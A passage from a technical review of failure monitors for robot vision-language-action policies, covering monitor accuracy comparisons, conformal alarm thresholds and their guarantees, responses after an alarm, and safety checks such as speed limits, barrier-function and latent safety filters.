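The predictor does use the actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with ones from another rollout of the same task, its time-weighted accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. But it predicts only a short way ahead, one action for OpenVLA and ten for the other policies. If the arm leaves the cup on the edge of the counter and the cup falls two seconds later, the prediction would not cover the fall, although the detector might still learn to recognize the precarious position.

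Such predictions are less useful if they take too long. Foresight takes about 0.18 seconds per check on a powerful processor, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may be too slow for agile tasks. ReAP's detector takes about 0.01 seconds and can check new images while the policy is executing a chunk of actions. Its predictor adds about 0.014 seconds to each policy decision.

### The best monitor depends on the measure

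Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with earlier monitors on LIBERO's ten long tasks. The table shows results for four of the monitors with OpenVLA, averaged over five threshold settings. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the first three. A missed failure has a detection time of 1, so one minus the detection time gives the credit for early alarms. The share of successes that were flagged can then be calculated from the time-weighted accuracy.

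| Monitor | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Average detection time | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | **0.701** | 0.770 | **0.326** | 81% | 27% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.641 | 49% | 12% |
| FIPER | 0.559 | **0.808** | 0.812 | 69% | 7% |
| logpZO | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.809 | 30% | 24% |

Of all the monitors tested, ReAP has the highest time-weighted accuracy, followed by SAFE. FIPER has the highest balanced accuracy because it rarely flags a successful run, but its alarms come late. ReAP is the better choice when an alarm has to stop the arm before it spills boiling water, but FIPER may be better if the robot is sorting plastic cups and a person has to cross the room for each false alarm.

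ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy in all four of Liu and colleagues' simulated comparisons, but the highest balanced accuracy in only one. On real robots, it led on time-weighted accuracy in two of three tasks, and SAFE led in the third, folding cloth.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the measure is the same. With OpenVLA on the same ten tasks, SAFE's simpler version had a balanced accuracy of 0.687 in Liu and colleagues' tests, but 0.823 on familiar tasks and 0.775 on held-out ones in Park and colleagues' tests. The teams used different rollouts, training labels and threshold settings. Liu and colleagues also used FIPER outside its original purpose. Römer and colleagues designed it for policies that learn one task and sample their actions at random. OpenVLA normally gives the same output for the same input, so Liu and colleagues had to make it sample.

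### Different policies give different warning signs

The best signal also depends on how a policy produces its actions. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested simple measurements of the commanded motion on three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT builds actions from a learned set of discrete codes, while ACT and Diffusion Policy produce continuous ones. The table gives the ROC-AUC for predicting failure.

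| Measurement | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Frequent reversals were a warning sign for all three policies. High jerk was a strong sign for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy, which tended to fail smoothly by stalling. Gupta attributes the difference to VQ-BeT's jumps between discrete codes. Both policies performed the same block-pushing task, so the task cannot explain the difference. Jerk's usefulness for ACT fell in between, but this is weaker evidence because ACT performed a different task with two arms.

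Speed-limit violations predicted failure poorly, although speed checks are common in robot software. A robot can obey the limits and still put the cup in the wrong place. Speed limits are still useful for keeping the arm from hitting someone hard.

Gupta calls the reversal rate a universal predictor, but three policies and two tasks are limited evidence for that claim. The study did not include OpenVLA or π0. The measurements also cover whole rollouts, so they show which motions accompany failure but not how early a monitor could have raised an alarm.

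Monitor accuracy also varies between larger policies. In Liu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, the LSTM version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.871 with π0 but only 0.528 with OpenVLA, which is close to guessing. A good result with one policy is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work with another, so engineers need to test the monitor again when they replace the policy.

### Whether a monitor shares the policy's blind spots

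SAFE and Hide-and-Seek read features that the policy has computed, so they must give the same score to two situations that produce identical features. In earlier tests on LIBERO, some policies reached for the usual object when the instruction named another. If a policy's features are the same for "cup" and "glass", a monitor that reads only those features can't detect that the arm is holding the wrong one.

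This also affects some novelty monitors. FIPER scores the novelty of the output from the policy's own image network, partly because unusual features are a better sign of failure than unusual pixels. That makes sense for a new tile pattern that the policy ignores, but a detail that leaves the policy's actions unchanged can still make them wrong, as when the arm tips a full cup as if it were empty.

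A policy can fail even when its features contain evidence of the problem. The features may indicate that the gripper is empty, but if the demonstrations contain no missed grasps, the policy has not learned to respond. A monitor trained on both successes and failures can learn what an empty gripper implies. SAFE's results on held-out tasks show that the features contain some evidence of failure. A monitor can also combine features over time, whereas many policies use only the latest images.

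Comparisons with outside monitors are mixed. ReAP's detector uses a separate image network. With OpenVLA, the detector on its own had a higher time-weighted accuracy than SAFE's simpler version (0.671 against 0.622), but with π0 its accuracy was slightly lower (0.750 against 0.758). Liu and colleagues' plot of OpenVLA's features shows little separation between success and failure, unlike the plot in *SAFE*. The two plots don't contradict each other, because they cover different policies and use different methods to reduce the features to two dimensions.

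None of these averages shows whether two monitors miss the same failures. If each misses 20 failures out of 100, both would miss about four if the misses are independent, but they could both miss all 20 if the same failures are hard for both. Sentinel's results come closest to testing this, because the vision-language model caught many failures that STAC missed. But STAC monitors the policy's actions, so this is evidence about confident mistakes in the output and provides little evidence about what the features contain.

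An independent monitor can also lack the information needed to detect a failure. ReAP and Foresight use camera images, as the policy does, so all three may miss the water in an opaque cup. A force sensor in the wrist could register the extra weight, so it would help more here than another network that uses the same images.

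## Setting alarm thresholds and what their guarantees cover

Most of the monitors in the previous section produce a failure score, and an alarm needs a threshold on that score. The usual way to set it is *conformal prediction*, which calculates a threshold from past examples and bounds the error rate if new cases come from the same source. Papers often describe this bound as a statistical guarantee, but it covers only false alarms, and a working robot may soon meet conditions in which it no longer holds.

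### A threshold from nine scores

Suppose the robot puts the cup in the sink successfully nine times. The monitor's highest score in each rollout, sorted from low to high, is:

0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 0.46, the highest score among nine successful rollouts, and the robot then completes a tenth successful rollout. If nothing sets this rollout apart from the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds 0.46 and causes a false alarm is one in ten. With the threshold at 0.38, the second-highest of the nine scores, the chance would be two in ten. This reasoning applies to any monitor, good or bad, whatever the distribution of its scores.

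The engineer chooses a tolerated false alarm rate α and collects *n* successful calibration rollouts. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of their scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If *k* is larger than *n*, there are too few rollouts for that α. A 10% rate requires at least 9 successful rollouts, a 5% rate 19 and a 1% rate 99.

Real-robot experiments often have too few calibration runs to support low false alarm rates. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%, but had only ten successful rollouts for each real task, too few to support a rate below about 9%. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) had only five calibration runs per real task. They set a 50% target for those tasks and did not report the false alarm rate on the real runs.

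The "+ 1" in the formula also matters when data are scarce. With 20 scores and α = 0.05, the ordinary 95th percentile is roughly the 19th smallest score, and a new success's score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary percentile, so it treats its stated rate as approximate.

The condition that nothing sets the new rollout apart is called *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent rollouts under the same conditions are exchangeable, but nine rollouts at noon and a tenth by lamplight may not be. Successive steps within one rollout generally aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before, so Agia calibrates on whole rollouts, each reduced to a single number.

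### A threshold that changes during the task

Scores often rise at difficult moments even when all goes well. A fixed threshold high enough for the grasp may be too high for the rest of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that varies over time, and *SAFE*, Foresight and Hide-and-Seek follow the same approach:

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ<sub>*t*</sub> at each moment *t*, and a measure of spread σ<sub>*t*</sub>.
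3. For each rollout in the second group, find its largest deviation above the mean, counted in spreads: the maximum over *t* of (*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − μ<sub>*t*</sub>)/σ<sub>*t*</sub>.
4. Apply the rule for *k* to these deviations to get a single number *q*.
5. During operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds μ<sub>*t*</sub> + *q*σ<sub>*t*</sub>.

The term *q*σ<sub>*t*</sub> is the *bandwidth*. Step 3 gives each rollout one number, so the argument about the nine scores applies unchanged. Here is an invented case with *q* = 2:

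| | Reaching | Grasping | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Spread | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.35 is ordinary during the grasp but raises an alarm while the arm is carrying the cup.

The band compares rollouts at the same elapsed time. If a cluttered counter slows the robot by five seconds, the robot may still be grasping when the threshold for carrying applies. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

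Setting a separate 95% threshold at every moment instead gives a successful rollout a new chance to raise a false alarm at each one. Römer and colleagues tried this with FIPER and note that their guarantee does not apply to it. The looser FIPER thresholds in the previous section were set this way and flagged 35% of successes. The band flagged only 16% but caught fewer failures (72% against 91%), and its time-weighted accuracy was slightly lower.

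### Counting steps instead of rollouts

Mahato and Ren tested an alarm whose threshold came from individual steps. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of one layer of OpenVLA to recognize the last steps before a failure. In their simulated tests, the black rectangle that cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17% caused many failures. A colour shift caused none in 100 episodes, so it could not be used to test the probe.

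On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.972. This is the chance that a step from the final stretch before a failure scores above a step from outside it, whereas the ROC-AUC values in earlier sections compare whole rollouts. But with unaltered images, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode.

The two results are compatible. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores on unaltered episodes, so about 5% of those steps exceed it by design. Their figures imply episodes of roughly 380 steps, or about 19 steps above the threshold per episode. A warning begins after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasts three steps, followed by a five-step pause, so one would expect a few warnings per episode. A threshold based on the highest score in each successful episode would have produced fewer warnings, but the paper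 doesn't report how many failures it would have caught.

In the main run, 43 of the 100 unaltered episodes failed, so some of the warnings may have been justified. Oddly, the colour shift produced fewer failures than no change at all, and the paper does not explain why.

The 0.972 is also weak evidence of how the probe would perform on new episodes. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so part of the score may come from situations already in the training data. When Mahato and Ren applied the probe to shaken images without retraining, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.689, even though those episodes also shared their tasks and starting states with the training data. They describe their results as showing that the steps can be told apart in hindsight, which is a weaker result than predicting failure in independent episodes.

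### What the guarantee leaves out

*SAFE* gives the standard guarantee for a threshold calibrated on whole rollouts. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the successful calibration rollouts, the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most α.

This guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that raised an alarm with 5% probability on each rollout, regardless of what the robot did, would satisfy the guarantee at α = 0.05 but miss about 95% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound concerns only recognizing successes, and that bounding misses would require failed rollouts for calibration.

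*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) derives such a bound by calibrating on failures separately from successes. In the invented example that introduced true and false alarm rates, the monitor's highest scores were 0.25, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90 in the five failures and 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70 in the five successes. If an alarm sounds at 0.25 or above, the monitor misses a new failure only if it scores below all five recorded failures, which has a probability of at most one in six. The monitor then catches at least 83% of failures on average, but it also flags three of the five successes (0.30, 0.45 and 0.70). Setting the threshold by α controls one kind of error, while the other depends on how well the scores separate failures from successes. The new bound also covers only failures like those in the calibration set, not kinds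 that nobody has recorded.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that conformal prediction met its bound on average, but many individual predictors violated it. With 19 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9<sup>19</sup>) that all 19 come from the lower 90% of the scores that successes produce. The monitor's true false alarm rate is then above 10%, and the engineer cannot tell from those 19 rollouts. With 199 rollouts, the chance of a rate above 10% is below 1%. The paper's alternative, PAC-Bayes, lets the designer set a limit on the chance that the bound fails.

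Calibrating on the training data also weakens the guarantee. Römer and colleagues trained their novelty score on the same successful rollouts they used for calibration. They report that this worked well in practice, but the proof requires separate sets because a monitor may give unusually low scores to rollouts it was trained on.

### When conditions change

A monitor for a generalist policy has to work on tasks that were not available for calibration. Park and colleagues point out that calibrating on known tasks and testing on new ones is standard practice, although the guarantee assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable. In *SAFE*'s tests on held-out tasks, the share of successful runs that raised no alarm stayed close to 1 − α on two of five benchmarks and fell below it on the other three.

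Xu and colleagues compared two remedies for monitors that were overly sensitive in changed scenes. When a simulated camera moved partway through a task, thresholds from ordinary rollouts still worked well. When real robots started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, thresholds calibrated on successful rollouts in the changed scene generally did better. That calibration requires collecting successful rollouts in every new setting, which is feasible for a factory bench but much less so for every home with a robot.

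Conditions can also drift while the robot stays in one place. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. Worn gripper pads might raise the scores of successful rollouts and cause false alarms, while a drifting sensor might lower the scores of failures so that the monitor misses them.

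### SAFECAST

*SAFECAST* tries to prepare a base monitor, SAFE, for such changes. It starts from ordinary tasks and adds distracting objects, changes the background or rewords the instruction. It then reruns the policy under the new conditions and adds these rollouts to the data used to train the monitor, calibrate the threshold, or both.

The real-robot tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting poses. The results below are *F1* scores averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

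| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with perturbed training data | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFE with perturbed calibration data | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE with both policies. But with π0, labelling every rollout a failure scores higher than any of the monitors. None of them exceeded 0.665, even at the best α tested.

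This has a lot to do with how F1 works. It combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × caught failures / (2 × caught failures + false alarms + missed failures)

The F1 formula does not include successes that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A trivial rule that always predicts failure misses no failures, so it scores well when most rollouts fail. Its F1 of 0.73 on the π0 test rollouts implies that about 58% of them failed. In 100 such rollouts, the rule would catch all 58 failures and raise 42 false alarms. A monitor that caught 35 of the failures with only five false alarms would be far more useful, but its F1 would be 0.71. If only 5% of rollouts failed, the trivial rule would score less than 0.10.

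So the comparison with 0.73 does not prove the monitors useless, but their F1 scores with π0 were low at α = 0.1, a more realistic setting than most of those in the average. SAFE scored 0.17 and SAFECAST scored 0.30. If their alarms were at least as reliable as random ones, SAFE caught only about one failure in ten and SAFECAST about one in five.

With π0, adding perturbed training data alone did better than SAFECAST. One likely reason is that successes in cluttered scenes tend to get higher scores, so including them in calibration raises the threshold. The calibration data for π0 also contained only 9 perturbed successes, alongside 14 ordinary ones.

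The ROC-AUC values in *SAFECAST* are not directly comparable with those elsewhere because they cover only part of the curve. *SAFECAST* varies α, plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate at each setting, and measures the area under the stretch those settings cover. If the false alarm rate never rises above 40%, even a perfect monitor cannot score more than 0.4. Always predicting failure scores 0.00, whereas ordinary ROC-AUC would give it 0.5. The values with π0, 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST, therefore don't show that either method is worse than guessing. The values can rank the methods in this one test, though a method may score higher simply because its settings cover more of the curve.

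Perturbed calibration data does not restore the guarantee, as *SAFECAST* acknowledges. If half of the calibration successes come from ordinary scenes and half from perturbed ones, a 5% bound applies to new rollouts drawn from the same mixture. The rate could be 1% in ordinary scenes and 9% in perturbed ones, and a home where every scene is cluttered would get the 9% rate. The bound does not cover kinds of change missing from the mixture. Adding more kinds of perturbation does not reliably help either. When the developers added changes in lighting and table texture to the distractors and rewording, the monitor generally did worse than with distractors and rewording alone.

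### How many alarms are real

When a policy rarely fails, most alarms can be false even if the monitor flags no more than a fraction α of successful rollouts. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes, and the policy fails in 5% of rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts, the monitor catches 45 of the 50 failures and also flags 95 of the 950 successes, so only about a third of its 140 alarms are real.

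| Policy's failure rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Tests of monitors often use difficult conditions or balanced sets of rollouts so that there are enough failures to count, and the top rows resemble those tests. A policy good enough to sell would fail less often, so the lower rows describe it better.

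For half of the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%, with detection still at 90%. That takes at least 109 successful calibration rollouts, and a stricter threshold usually catches fewer failures. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a false alarm is compared with the harm a failure would do. Eleven needless pauses for every real failure may be acceptable if the failure is a scald and each pause lasts two seconds, but not if a person has to drive to the site each time.

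### False alarms over a long task

A false-alarm bound for one subtask is weaker over a whole job. Suppose a monitor set to α = 0.05 raises false alarms at exactly that rate on each of ten subtasks, and the robot completes all of them. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. As with the product rule for successes, the true figure depends on how often false alarms on different subtasks occur in the same run, and can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

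An engineer can divide the allowance and use α = 0.005 for each subtask. This keeps the total at or below 5% however the alarms are related, but each subtask needs at least 199 successful calibration rollouts. Or the engineer can calibrate on the highest score over the entire job, which needs only 19 rollouts for a 5% bound, but the robot must complete the whole job in each one. Collecting these would take about 32 attempts at the 60% success rate from the earlier ten-item example, and about 950 for a policy that finishes one job in fifty.

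The same arithmetic applies to running several monitors at once. If two monitors each have a 5% bound on false alarms and either one can raise the alarm, the combined bound is 10%. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high, which keeps the bound at 5% but misses more failures.

### Recalibrating in service

Jadhav and colleagues adjust the threshold as the robot works. An alarm can only be false in a successful rollout, so their threshold τ moves only after successes. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.05, it moves like this:

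- After a success with a false alarm, τ rises by 0.045.
- After a success without an alarm, τ falls by 0.005.

The threshold τ has no net change when one in ten successful runs raises a false alarm, which is the 10% target. If the light fades and successful runs start scoring higher, the extra false alarms raise τ until the rate returns to 10%.

This rule's guarantee does not need exchangeability. After *N* successes, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/*N* of the target, however the scores change, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. With a 10% target, the bound allows a rate as high as 31% after 100 successes and about 12% after 1,000. Because it covers the whole history, a month with few false alarms in an old kitchen can offset a week with many in a new one. Like the ordinary guarantee, it does not limit missed failures.

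In simulations with changing light, objects, cameras and wear, the false alarm rate averaged 8 to 9% in each set of tests, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the threshold after every rollout instead of only after successes. Correct alarms during failures then raised the threshold too, and on one set of tasks the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, down from 94%. The 94% counts alarms at any point in a failed rollout. Failed rollouts in this simulation always run to the time limit, so even an alarm based only on elapsed time would have caught all of them, with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

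Moving the threshold cannot help if failures no longer score higher than successes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings of 434 runs by four VLA models on real robot arms, switching the task or the policy version without signalling the change to the monitor. A monitor fixed in advance had an average within-task ROC-AUC of 0.62 on the original task and 0.54 after a switch. Their method, SFF, refits the monitor's last layer after each outcome and reached 0.66 after the switch. But SFF was no better than the fixed monitor in the first ten runs after a switch, and it was worse on the original task, at 0.56. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run it live on a robot.

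All of this depends on knowing how each rollout ended. A simulator can report the outcome automatically, but in a kitchen a person or another system has to check whether the cup is in the sink. A late label delays the threshold update, and a wrong label moves the threshold in the wrong direction.

Stopping the robot after an alarm also prevents anyone from finding out whether the rollout would have succeeded. If every alarm ends the rollout and the system leaves those rollouts out of its updates, the only successes it records are those without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold and nothing raises it, so false alarms become steadily more common, but none are recorded. To avoid this, a person could judge whether each stopped rollout was really failing, or the robot could continue after some alarms where a failure would do no harm.

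## What the robot does after an alarm, and safety checks outside the policy

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the robot has a better option than continuing and enough time to take it. The table lists six ways an arm carrying a full cup to the sink could respond to an alarm, with rough times.

| Response | Time needed | A case where it makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: brake and cut the power | Under a second | A walking humanoid falls over |
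| Hold: keep still with the motors on | Under a second to start, then until help comes | The gripper is holding a hot pan in a child's path |
| Back off: return to an earlier position | A few seconds | A tea towel has caught on the gripper, and the arm drags the dishes along with it |
| Retry | As long as the subtask | Each attempt pushes the cup closer to the edge |
| Replan | Seconds, or over half a minute with a large model | The child keeps moving while the model computes |
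| Hand over to a person | Seconds if somebody is watching, otherwise minutes | The person tilts the cup without knowing that it is full |

A slow response usually needs a fast one first. If the cup will tip in two seconds and the operator needs three to look up and take the controls, the arm has to hold the cup level in the meantime. Returning control to the policy can also go wrong. Larchenko and colleagues' policy regained control from GPT-6 Astra and failed at the same precise step.

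A robot can combine backing off with retrying. *Rewind-IL* (2026) describes a method that stores safe intermediate states of a task, returns the robot to the latest one after an alarm and restarts the policy from there. This can reverse the arm's movement but can't undo effects such as a spill. Moving at all may be the wrong response, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision (see the next section).

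### From detection to standstill

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a full time budget for one stop. The robot, a two-legged Unitree G1, carries small cubes along a conveyor at a Siemens lab. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guards the open side. Cutting the power would make the robot fall, so the stop command makes its balance controller bring it to a stand.

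| Stage | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller decides to stop | 15 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 ms | 39 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 365 ms | 1,120 ms |

If the message doesn't arrive, a watchdog timer triggers the stop after at most 192 milliseconds, which raises the slowest total to about 1.27 seconds. At the walking speed used in ISO 13855, 1.6 metres per second, a person could get two metres past the curtain in that time. The workspace measures only 3 by 1.5 metres, and a robot walking towards the person needs even more room.

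Most of the delay is mechanical, but a slow monitor can change that. A camera-based monitor that took 200 milliseconds instead of 11 would add 30 centimetres to the required distance. The 14 seconds that GPT-4o took per answer in Sentinel would add 22 metres.

The robot can also fall if it stops too abruptly. When one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in 12 trials, and the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%.

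### Whether acting on alarms helps

Most of the monitor results so far are *offline* scores, computed from recorded rollouts. In a *closed-loop* test, the alarm changes what the robot does, so the result also depends on how the robot responds.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a real two-armed robot that packs reels into a tote. The robot had 18 failures over 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, scripted recoveries fixed 13, and the robot completed 35 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery. The test had no comparison without the monitor, but if each recovery saved a different trial that would otherwise have failed, the robot would have completed 22 trials without the recoveries.

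It is hard to judge this gain from the monitor's offline score. On a deliberately difficult set of recordings from four tasks, its average precision for failures was 72%. Average precision summarizes the share of alarms that are real as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. The offline score covers short windows of video, whereas the closed-loop test counts failure events and recoveries on one task.

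*VLA-Corrector* (2026) reports that in simulation, 79% of its triggers were justified and 75 to 77% of recoveries succeeded. A recovery rate alone doesn't show how many of those rollouts would have succeeded without help.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, estimated how likely a robot was to finish its task from different points in a rollout. They saved the simulator's state every few steps and reran the rollout many times from each saved point. In some reruns the policy continued as normal. In others the robot first paused, put down anything it was holding and raised its arm. They called a point recoverable if the robot's estimated chance of finishing from there within the time limit was at least 50%.

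With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 14 of 66 failed rollouts had a recoverable point if the policy simply continued, and 33 had one if the scripted recovery was used. For π0.5, the total was 25 of 55 failed rollouts with or without the script. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by adding noise to its actions, the script lowered the total from 51 of 87 to 41. So a recovery routine that helps one policy may hurt another.

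They also calculated whether stopping and starting over reduced the total effort per completed task, counting a reset as 1 unit and a typical successful rollout as 0.1. One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for some time. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each correct alarm saved little time. It also flagged 7.25% of successes, while intervening would have reduced effort only if that rate were below 1.0%. Acting on its alarms raised the effort per completed task by about 28% compared with never intervening. Even if a monitor caught every failure at the first step, its false alarm rate would have to stay below about 3% for intervening to reduce effort.

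In the two main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening, although most scored well on detection measures. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. A monitor modelled on SAFE saved money in some tests of the weakened policies, which failed more often.

These results depend heavily on the kind of failure. Every failure in the study was a harmless timeout, so an alarm could save only time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same calculation would give a break-even false-alarm rate of about 11%. The monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate would then be worth using.

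### Limits on force, speed and distance

Some checks work without predicting whether the task will fail. A controller can cap the speed of each joint or stop the arm when a force sensor registers too much resistance. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, describes two ways of sharing a workspace with people. *Power and force limiting* keeps contact gentle enough not to injure anyone. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot to prevent contact.

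In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The classical separation rule assumes that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 metres per second, and adds a margin of 25 centimetres. At a robot speed of 1 metre per second, the required distance has three parts:

- The person walks 0.88 metres during the 0.55 seconds that the arm needs to react and brake.
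- The arm travels 0.35 metres in the same time.
- The margin adds 0.25 metres.

The total is 1.48 metres. At half the speed, 0.94 metres is enough, and at 0.49 metres the arm has to stand still.

The rule is simple, but the arm gets much less done when somebody works nearby. It completed only 41 laps of its task in a simulated run of just over four hours with recorded human movements.

### Safety filters

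A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces the action if it would lead out of a set of safe states. One common version uses a *control barrier function* *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative otherwise. When the policy proposes an action *a*, the filter chooses the closest action *a*′ that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

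where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under *a*′, and γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. At the boundary, *h* is zero and may not fall further, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from the tap. If *d* is its distance from the tap in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.1, and the rule limits its speed towards the tap to γ(*d* − 0.1). With γ = 2, the limit is 1 metre per second at 60 centimetres and 0.2 metres per second at 20 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second at 20 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 0.2. The guarantee holds only if *d* is correct and the arm can follow the new command.

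Parma and colleagues built a filter that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the arm and the person during an emergency stop. The arm can slow down or swerve slightly instead of halting. It completed 789 laps in the same simulated run and reached 93% of its target points. A version with no limit on swerving completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points.

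In real tests, the arm was sometimes inside the minimum distance and still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse quickly enough. The filter also has to compute each command within two milliseconds. It missed this deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and when it did, it repeated the previous command.

### Learned filters that avoid unfamiliar states

It is hard to write a formula for *h* when the danger is a spill or a toppling stack. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced filters that learn such dangers from images. A world model compresses the images into a *latent state* *z*, a list of numbers, and predicts how it will change after each action. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the failure has already happened. Apart from a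 discount factor used in training, the filter then learns the value

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*z*′)}

where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*. *V* is the worst margin that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A cup that is tipping too fast to save has a positive ℓ but a negative *V*, because the water is still inside but will spill whatever the arm does. If the proposed action would bring *V* close to zero or below, a learned backup policy chooses the action instead. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new danger with an image at run time.

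*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats unfamiliar predictions as failures too, because world models can be too optimistic about unfamiliar situations. Several trained networks each predict the next latent state, and *u* measures how much they disagree. Conformal prediction on whole recorded runs sets a threshold ε for *u*. The new margin is the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and κ(ε − *u*), where κ is a positive constant, so it is negative whenever *u* exceeds ε.

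They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each column covers 1,000 starting positions.

| | No filter | Known failures only | Known failures and unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Failure | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions replaced | 0% | 7% | 38% |

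The filter halved the failures but replaced more than a third of the policy's actions. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty reduced failures to 18%, but success fell to 54%, lower than with no filter. The team also used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of them toppled it with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the older one.

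The statistical guarantee limits only how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state with no visual distractions, and note that predictions can be wrong even on familiar input.

### Checks that inherit perception errors

A check outside the policy can still use the same faulty information as the policy.

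| Check | Information it needs | An error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed limit | Joint sensors | A faulty joint sensor |
| Contact force limit | Force or motor-current sensors | A sensor that reads too low |
| Light curtain | Interrupted beams | A person who is already inside |
| Separation monitoring | Position and speed of people | A person hidden behind a cupboard door |
| Barrier-function filter | Every quantity in *h* | An outdated obstacle position |
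| Latent filter | Images and a learned world model | Water in an opaque cup |

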